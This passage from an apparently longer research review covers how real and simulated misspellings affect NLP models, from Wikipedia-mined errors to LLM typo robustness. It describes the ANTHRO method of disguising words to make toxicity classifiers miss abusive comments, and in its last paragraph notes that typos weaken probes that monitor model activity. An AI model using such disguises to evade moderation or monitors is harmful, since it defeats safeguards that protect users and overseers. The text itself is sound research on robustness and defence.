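The loss is lowest when p = q. The model can bring it to zero by never changing its verdict if every edit is harmless (q = 0), or by always changing it if every edit reverses the verdict (q = 1). In either case, lowering the loss doesn't require the model to learn anything more. With an equal mix, the loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69, unless the model learns to distinguish the two kinds of edit.

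Aarnes and Setty found something close to this when they used a program to alter true claims. They rewrote some harmlessly, for instance by changing "50 years" to "about 50 years". In others they changed or hid the number and counted the result as false.

| Training claims | Unaltered true claims | Harmless rewrites | Claims made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 95.8% | 95.8% | 8.7% |
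| Unaltered, and with random wrong numbers | 94.7% | 58.9% | 80.6% |
| Unaltered, and with all six types of alteration | 93.2% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The model trained without alterations kept confirming claims after their numbers had changed. Adding random wrong numbers corrected most of these mistakes but made the model less likely to accept claims after harmless rewrites. When a rewrite replaced an exact figure with a range that contained it, the model accepted the claim only 18% of the time. The model trained on the full set of alterations, which included harmful and harmless ones, did well on both.

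The copy trained only on VitaminC showed a similar imbalance on QuanTemp. It scored 92.3% on claims whose numbers had changed in value but 72.7% on claims whose numbers had changed only in form. Part of this gap may come from QuanTemp's longer evidence, typically 535 words compared with 26 in VitaminC, since the copy scored only 79.3% even on unaltered claims.

None of these studies trained a model on both harmless and factual edits from Wikipedia, although the same edit histories contain both. Training on both would require sorting them reliably, because a factual change labeled as harmless would teach the model to ignore new facts. Neither automatic sorting method is good enough for this yet. Checking whether the answer still appears in the text lets through edits that make the question unanswerable, and the best classifier misclassifies many edits.

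## Collecting misspellings and disguised words that people actually write

When Wikipedia editors correct a misspelled word, the edit history records how somebody misspelled it. If an editor changed "recieve" to "receive", a program can replace "receive" with "recieve" in any other sentence. The new sentence is partly synthetic because the misspelling is natural but a program chose where to put it.

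Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, used lists of errors that people had actually written to test translation into English. The French errors came from Wikipedia edits, the German ones from Wikipedia edits and language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. Replacing every listed word with an error changed between 40% and 51% of the words in the test sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

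The table shows BLEU scores for French from a network that builds each word's representation from its letters. The keyboard errors are synthetic and replace one letter in every word with the letter on a neighbouring key.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| With keyboard errors | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| With real errors | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
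| With scrambled, keyboard and real errors mixed | 37.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Real errors cut the score of the network trained on clean text by more than half, and losses were similar for German and Czech. Google Translate's score on the French sentences fell from 43.3 to 16.7, and running a spell-checker first raised it only to 21.4.

Models that were robust to synthetic keyboard errors were not robust to real errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the real German errors and found that 34% spelled the word as it sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out letters. Their synthetic errors included neither type.

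Training on real errors helped a great deal, but the training and test errors came from the same list. The French list had fewer than three misspellings per word on average, so the network could memorize many of them. The training text also rarely contained the correct spelling of a listed word, which probably explains why the network's score on clean text fell by 14 points.

### A better mix of synthetic errors

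Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, suspected that the earlier synthetic errors were the wrong ones. Their program left 60% of the training words unchanged and gave each remaining word one of four errors with equal probability: a deleted, inserted or replaced letter, or two swapped letters. It drew new errors on every pass through the data so that the network could not memorise them.

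On German text with real errors in 39% of the words, the training raised BLEU from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. The score on clean text fell by only 0.7 points. In Czech, the same training recovered about a fifth of the loss. Deletions mattered most, which fits the many missing letters Belinkov and Bisk had found. Training without deletions gave a German score of only 15.0.

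This result is closer to what Wu and colleagues later found in reading comprehension, where synthetic edits also helped with natural ones. But most of the benefit appeared at error rates far above those of ordinary writing. When 2.4% of the German words contained real errors, the gain was 0.2 points.

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested translation of Reddit posts between English and French, without inserting errors, and the training made almost no difference. They point out that such posts contain few misspellings and differ from standard text mainly in new words, slang, grammar and shortened forms such as "catho" for "catholique". A model that handles typing errors well can therefore still translate informal writing poorly.

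### Finding disguised words by their sound

Correction lists also miss most deliberate misspellings. Someone may write "dirrrty" for emphasis, "vac-cine" to get past a filter or "repubLIEcans" as an insult. Nobody goes back through old comments to correct these, so no edit history links them to the usual spelling.

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, built a program called ANTHRO that finds the link through sound. It works in four steps:

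1. It takes a pool of about 18 million texts from nine collections, mostly comments on news sites. The researchers chose collections with a lot of abusive language because disguised words are common there.
2. It gives every word a sound code, using an extended version of SOUNDEX, a system designed for surnames. SOUNDEX keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits. ANTHRO keeps the first k + 1 characters and treats look-alikes such as @ and a as the same letter.
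3. It stores all words with the same code together.
4. To find variants of a word, it looks up the other words with that code and keeps those within d edits. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character.

The set of variants of a word w is therefore

variants(w) = { v : code(v) = code(w) and edits(v, w) ≤ d }

Suppose k is 1 and the pool contains "dirty" and "dirrrty". The code for "dirty" starts with its first two letters, DI. The r becomes 6, the t becomes 3, the y is dropped, and a zero fills the last place, giving DI630. Repeated consonants count once, so "dirrrty" has the same code. It differs from "dirty" by two inserted letters, so ANTHRO accepts it as a variant if d is 2 but not if d is 1.

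Neither condition checks what a word means. "Dirt" also has the code DI630 and is one edit away from "dirty", so it would count as a variant. Raising k or lowering d removes some false matches but also loses real variants. For the main experiments, the researchers set both k and d to 1, which excludes "dirrrty".

ANTHRO extracted more than 600,000 variants, counting different capitalisations separately. To check whether people use such spellings, Le and colleagues generated variants of about 3,000 offensive words and looked for them in 34 million news comments. They found 55.7% of ANTHRO's variants and 7.1% of those from TextBugger, an earlier program that invents variants by rule. ANTHRO had some advantage because most of its pool also came from news comments.

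### Meaning and naturalness

Le and colleagues then used the variants to attack classifiers that detect toxic comments. ANTHRO disguised the most influential words in a comment until the classifier stopped flagging it. For comments where both ANTHRO and TextBugger had fooled the classifier, the researchers showed people the original and both altered versions. They asked which version kept the meaning better and which a person was more likely to have written, and they allowed "can't decide" as an answer.

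Crowd workers gave ANTHRO 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for naturalness, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that ANTHRO always won. Professional annotators gave it 0.75 and 0.70. All four results were statistically significant, although each was based on only about 50 comparisons. Judges preferred "faiilure" to TextBugger's "faioure", for example, and some said they relied on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube.

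These scores show only that ANTHRO's texts were better than TextBugger's. One version of a comment could have won even if both had lost some of the original meaning.

### Training a toxicity classifier on the variants

To defend BERT against ANTHRO, Le and colleagues mined a second set of variants from 34 million other news comments and used them to alter BERT's training texts. On three datasets, ANTHRO fooled ordinary BERT in 71% to 82% of attempts, compared with 30% to 41% for BERT trained on the altered texts.

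A network that read only the sound codes did even better, with attacks succeeding in at most 15% of attempts. The design makes this nearly certain, since ANTHRO swaps words that share a code. When the attack could also use TextBugger's variants, which often change the sound, it succeeded against that network in up to 92% of attempts on one dataset.

The researchers also compared the retrained BERT with the Perspective API, a Google service that many publishers use to score comments for toxicity. They replaced random words in 200 toxic comments with mined variants. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they replaced a quarter of the words and to 0.82 when they replaced half. The retrained BERT stayed fairly steady and outperformed Perspective by 3% to 14%.

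Le and colleagues call this score precision, which normally means the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The test contained only toxic comments, so that share would always be 100%, and the score is presumably the share of comments that the classifier flagged. A classifier that flagged everything would then get a perfect score. The comparison doesn't show whether the retrained BERT also flagged more harmless comments, which would be a serious fault in a moderation tool.

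BERT also had an advantage because it had trained on comments from the same dataset as the test comments, and the same program had mined the variants used in both. The experiment is good evidence that training on mined spellings helps with other mined spellings, but weaker evidence that the new classifier was better than Perspective overall.

### NoisyHate, a test set that people checked

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a test set from ANTHRO's variants and added the human check that the mining lacked. They started with about 2 million public comments already labelled for toxicity, and removed duplicates and texts with non-standard words. They then found the word in each comment whose removal most changed a BERT classifier's prediction, and automatically replaced it with a mined variant, favouring rarer kinds of disguise so that repeated letters would not dominate.

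This produced 2,120 altered comments. Five crowd workers compared each one with the original, found the changed word and rated how well it could stand in for the usual spelling. The researchers discarded the tasks in which workers had failed to find the changed word, which left 1,707 comments. About a fifth of these failed the quality check because the substitute was poor, leaving 1,339. Workers rejected 11% of disguises with a hidden word, such as "repubLIEcans", and more than 30% of those that left out letters or used special characters.

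Perspective recognised 81.4% of the original comments as toxic and 67.2% of the altered ones. BERT recognised 55.7% of the altered comments. A version of RoBERTa trained on tweets did best on the originals, at 91.5%, but worse than BERT on the altered comments. Disguising one important word lowered Perspective's detection rate by 14 percentage points, about as much as replacing half the words at random did in the earlier experiment. Like that experiment, NoisyHate cannot be used to measure false alarms, because all its comments are toxic.

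NoisyHate combines real comments with real misspellings, but in most cases the person who wrote the comment didn't use the misspelling. Someone who disguises one insult may also disguise the next word or change the whole sentence. The test is closer to real use than one with invented misspellings, but it is not a sample of comments people wrote to avoid a filter.

Such tests also become outdated. Ye and colleagues repeated examples from older attacks and found that several no longer worked on Perspective. Adding an extra "i" to "idiot" had once lowered a comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20, but in 2022 the altered comment scored 0.88.

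### Correcting the spelling first

A developer could restore the usual spelling before classifying the text instead of training the classifier on disguised words. Ye and colleagues tried four spell-checkers on NoisyHate. Google's suggestions recovered the original word in 75.5% of cases, a simple program based on word frequency and edit distance in 72.8%, and the other two in 63.3% and 58.3%. Google corrected only 32% of the words with special characters, compared with 81% for the simple program, so combining tools might work better than using any one of them.

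*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) turns ANTHRO's method into a searchable database of more than 2 million spellings and keeps adding new ones from social media. To correct a word, it looks up English words with a similar sound and spelling, then uses BERT to choose the one that best fits the sentence. Context could help with pairs such as "dirt" and "dirty", which the sound code cannot distinguish.

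But a disguised spelling may carry its own meaning. When CrypText's developers searched tweets from November 2021 for "vaccine", 46% of the results were negative. Adding disguised spellings of the word to the search raised the share to 61%. Changing "vac-cine" back to "vaccine" keeps the topic but removes a clue to the writer's attitude, and correcting "repubLIEcans" removes the insult. The same correction can therefore preserve the label for a model that sorts posts by subject but change it for one that judges their tone.

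ANTHRO's sound code works only for English and compares single words. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) uses rules to produce a wider range of disguises. A classifier trained on them misclassified 27% of texts whose disguise kept the pronunciation, 35% of those with altered spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with inserted symbols or emojis. If English is similar, mining by sound finds the disguises that are easier to classify and misses some of the harder ones.

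### Real misspellings in larger language models

Later language models handle misspelled text much better than the translation systems of 2017 did. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), summarising earlier tests, describes GPT-4 as the most robust of the models compared and close to human readers. Smaller open models still lose accuracy on misspelled text.

In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) measured the losses of nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters. They searched the edit histories of 320,000 Wikipedia pages for pairs of removed and added words that differed by one character. The resulting WikiTypo collection has 3,300 to 15,000 entries each for English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish. A program put these errors into about 9% to 15% of the words in the test sentences.

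After training on clean text, the models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average across three tasks, but only two of the tasks used WikiTypo. The third, finding the names of people, places and organisations, used simulated keyboard errors because Wikipedia's corrections contain few names. The table shows the losses for five of the models.

| Model | Inference, real errors | Recognising requests, real errors | Finding names, simulated errors |
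|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, 0.2 billion | 6.5 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| XLM-R, 0.3 billion | 6.1 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 5.7 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| BLOOM, 7 billion | 5.4 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| mT5, 13 billion | 4.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

BLOOM had the largest average loss, mainly because of the simulated errors. On the two tasks with real errors, the nine models lost between 2.4 and 3.6 points on average. BLOOM lost 3.0, and mBERT lost the most. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not test BLOOM in German or Turkish, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that models with BLOOM's and Falcon's design are more vulnerable to real misspellings.

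The difference between tasks is more reliable. All nine models lost less than 1 point at recognising what a user was asking for, such as playing an album, and more than 4 points at deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues note that the inference examples were longer and contained about three times as many errors. Many requests also contain several words that reveal their purpose, so a model can misread one and still identify the request.

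The rule for collecting errors may have made the inference test too hard. If an editor changed "not" to "now", the pair counts as a misspelling because the words differ by one character. Replacing "now" with "not" in a test sentence can reverse the correct answer, and a model that reads the sentence correctly is then marked wrong. One of the paper's German examples changes "hören" ("hear") to "hörten" ("heard"), which is a different form of the verb rather than a misspelling. Nobody removed such pairs by hand, whereas crowd workers did for NoisyHate.

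*Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022) had already used errors from Wikipedia edits to test multilingual models. To make the models more robust, it proposed further pretraining with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give a sentence and its misspelled version similar representations. Pairs such as "now" and "not", where the swap changes the label, would harm this training too.

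### When simulated typing errors are good enough

A program can produce any number of typing errors, each paired with its correct spelling. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MulTypo, a program designed to make such errors realistic. It follows each language's keyboard layout, replacing letters with their neighbours and swapping two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It makes more errors in long words and never changes numbers or the first letter of a word.

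In 11 of 12 languages, readers found sentences altered by MulTypo more natural than sentences with random errors. In English, they accepted an average of 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences, compared with about 5 with random errors.

The team tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. With errors in 10% of words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. Size helped less consistently in the Qwen family. Scores fell more on mathematical problems than on inference, perhaps because one misread word can make every later step of a calculation wrong.

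Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo's errors directly with those in WikiTypo, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in four languages. The table shows the model's scores.

| Words altered | Source of errors | Inference | Reading | Exam questions | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | WikiTypo | 57.7 | 73.1 | 37.8 | 53.3 | 35.2 |
| 10% | MulTypo | 55.8 | 76.6 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 35.4 |
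| 70% | WikiTypo | 38.8 | 52.7 | 30.5 | 16.4 | 22.5 |
| 70% | MulTypo | 43.2 | 61.9 | 31.3 | 38.8 | 29.7 |

At the lower rate, the effects of the simulated and mined errors differed by at most a point in mathematics and translation, at most 4 points in inference and reading, and almost 6 points on the exam questions. At 70%, the simulated errors were far too mild in mathematics, where the mined errors left less than half the score. Few people make errors in 70% of their words, so the lower rate is the more useful guide.

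Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo's errors with random errors and WikiTypo on five tasks at three error rates. The model scored highest with MulTypo's errors in 12 of the 15 cases, which contradicts their description of MulTypo's effect as generally lying between those of the other two. Either real misspellings are harder than keyboard slips, or WikiTypo contains too many changes of meaning. Zhao and colleagues mention that WikiTypo includes such changes, but they did not repeat the comparison without them.

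The simulation also covers only typing slips on a physical keyboard. It leaves out mistakes made on touchscreens or introduced by automatic correction, and it does not imitate people who spell a word as it sounds, confuse two grammatical forms or disguise a word on purpose.

The gap is wider for languages in which people don't type the final characters directly. Japanese writers usually type sounds in Roman letters, and software converts them to Japanese script. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" ("participation"), which the software converts to two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k". A program that deletes or swaps characters in the finished text would not produce this error.

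Mibayashi and Ohshima simulated the whole process and tested eleven models on 384 questions. Swapped and replaced keystrokes consistently lowered accuracy, while choosing the wrong word with the same sound had a fairly small effect. The sound-alike words came from a short prepared list, so the small effect may not hold for all such mistakes. Existing collections of corrections from Japanese Wikipedia and GitHub could show which of the simulated errors people make most often.

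A simulation can also reveal a weakness without measuring how common it is. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that simulated typing errors largely didn't change how models interpreted a request, but did weaken probes, which are small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity. They do not claim that their mix of errors matches that of any measured group of users.
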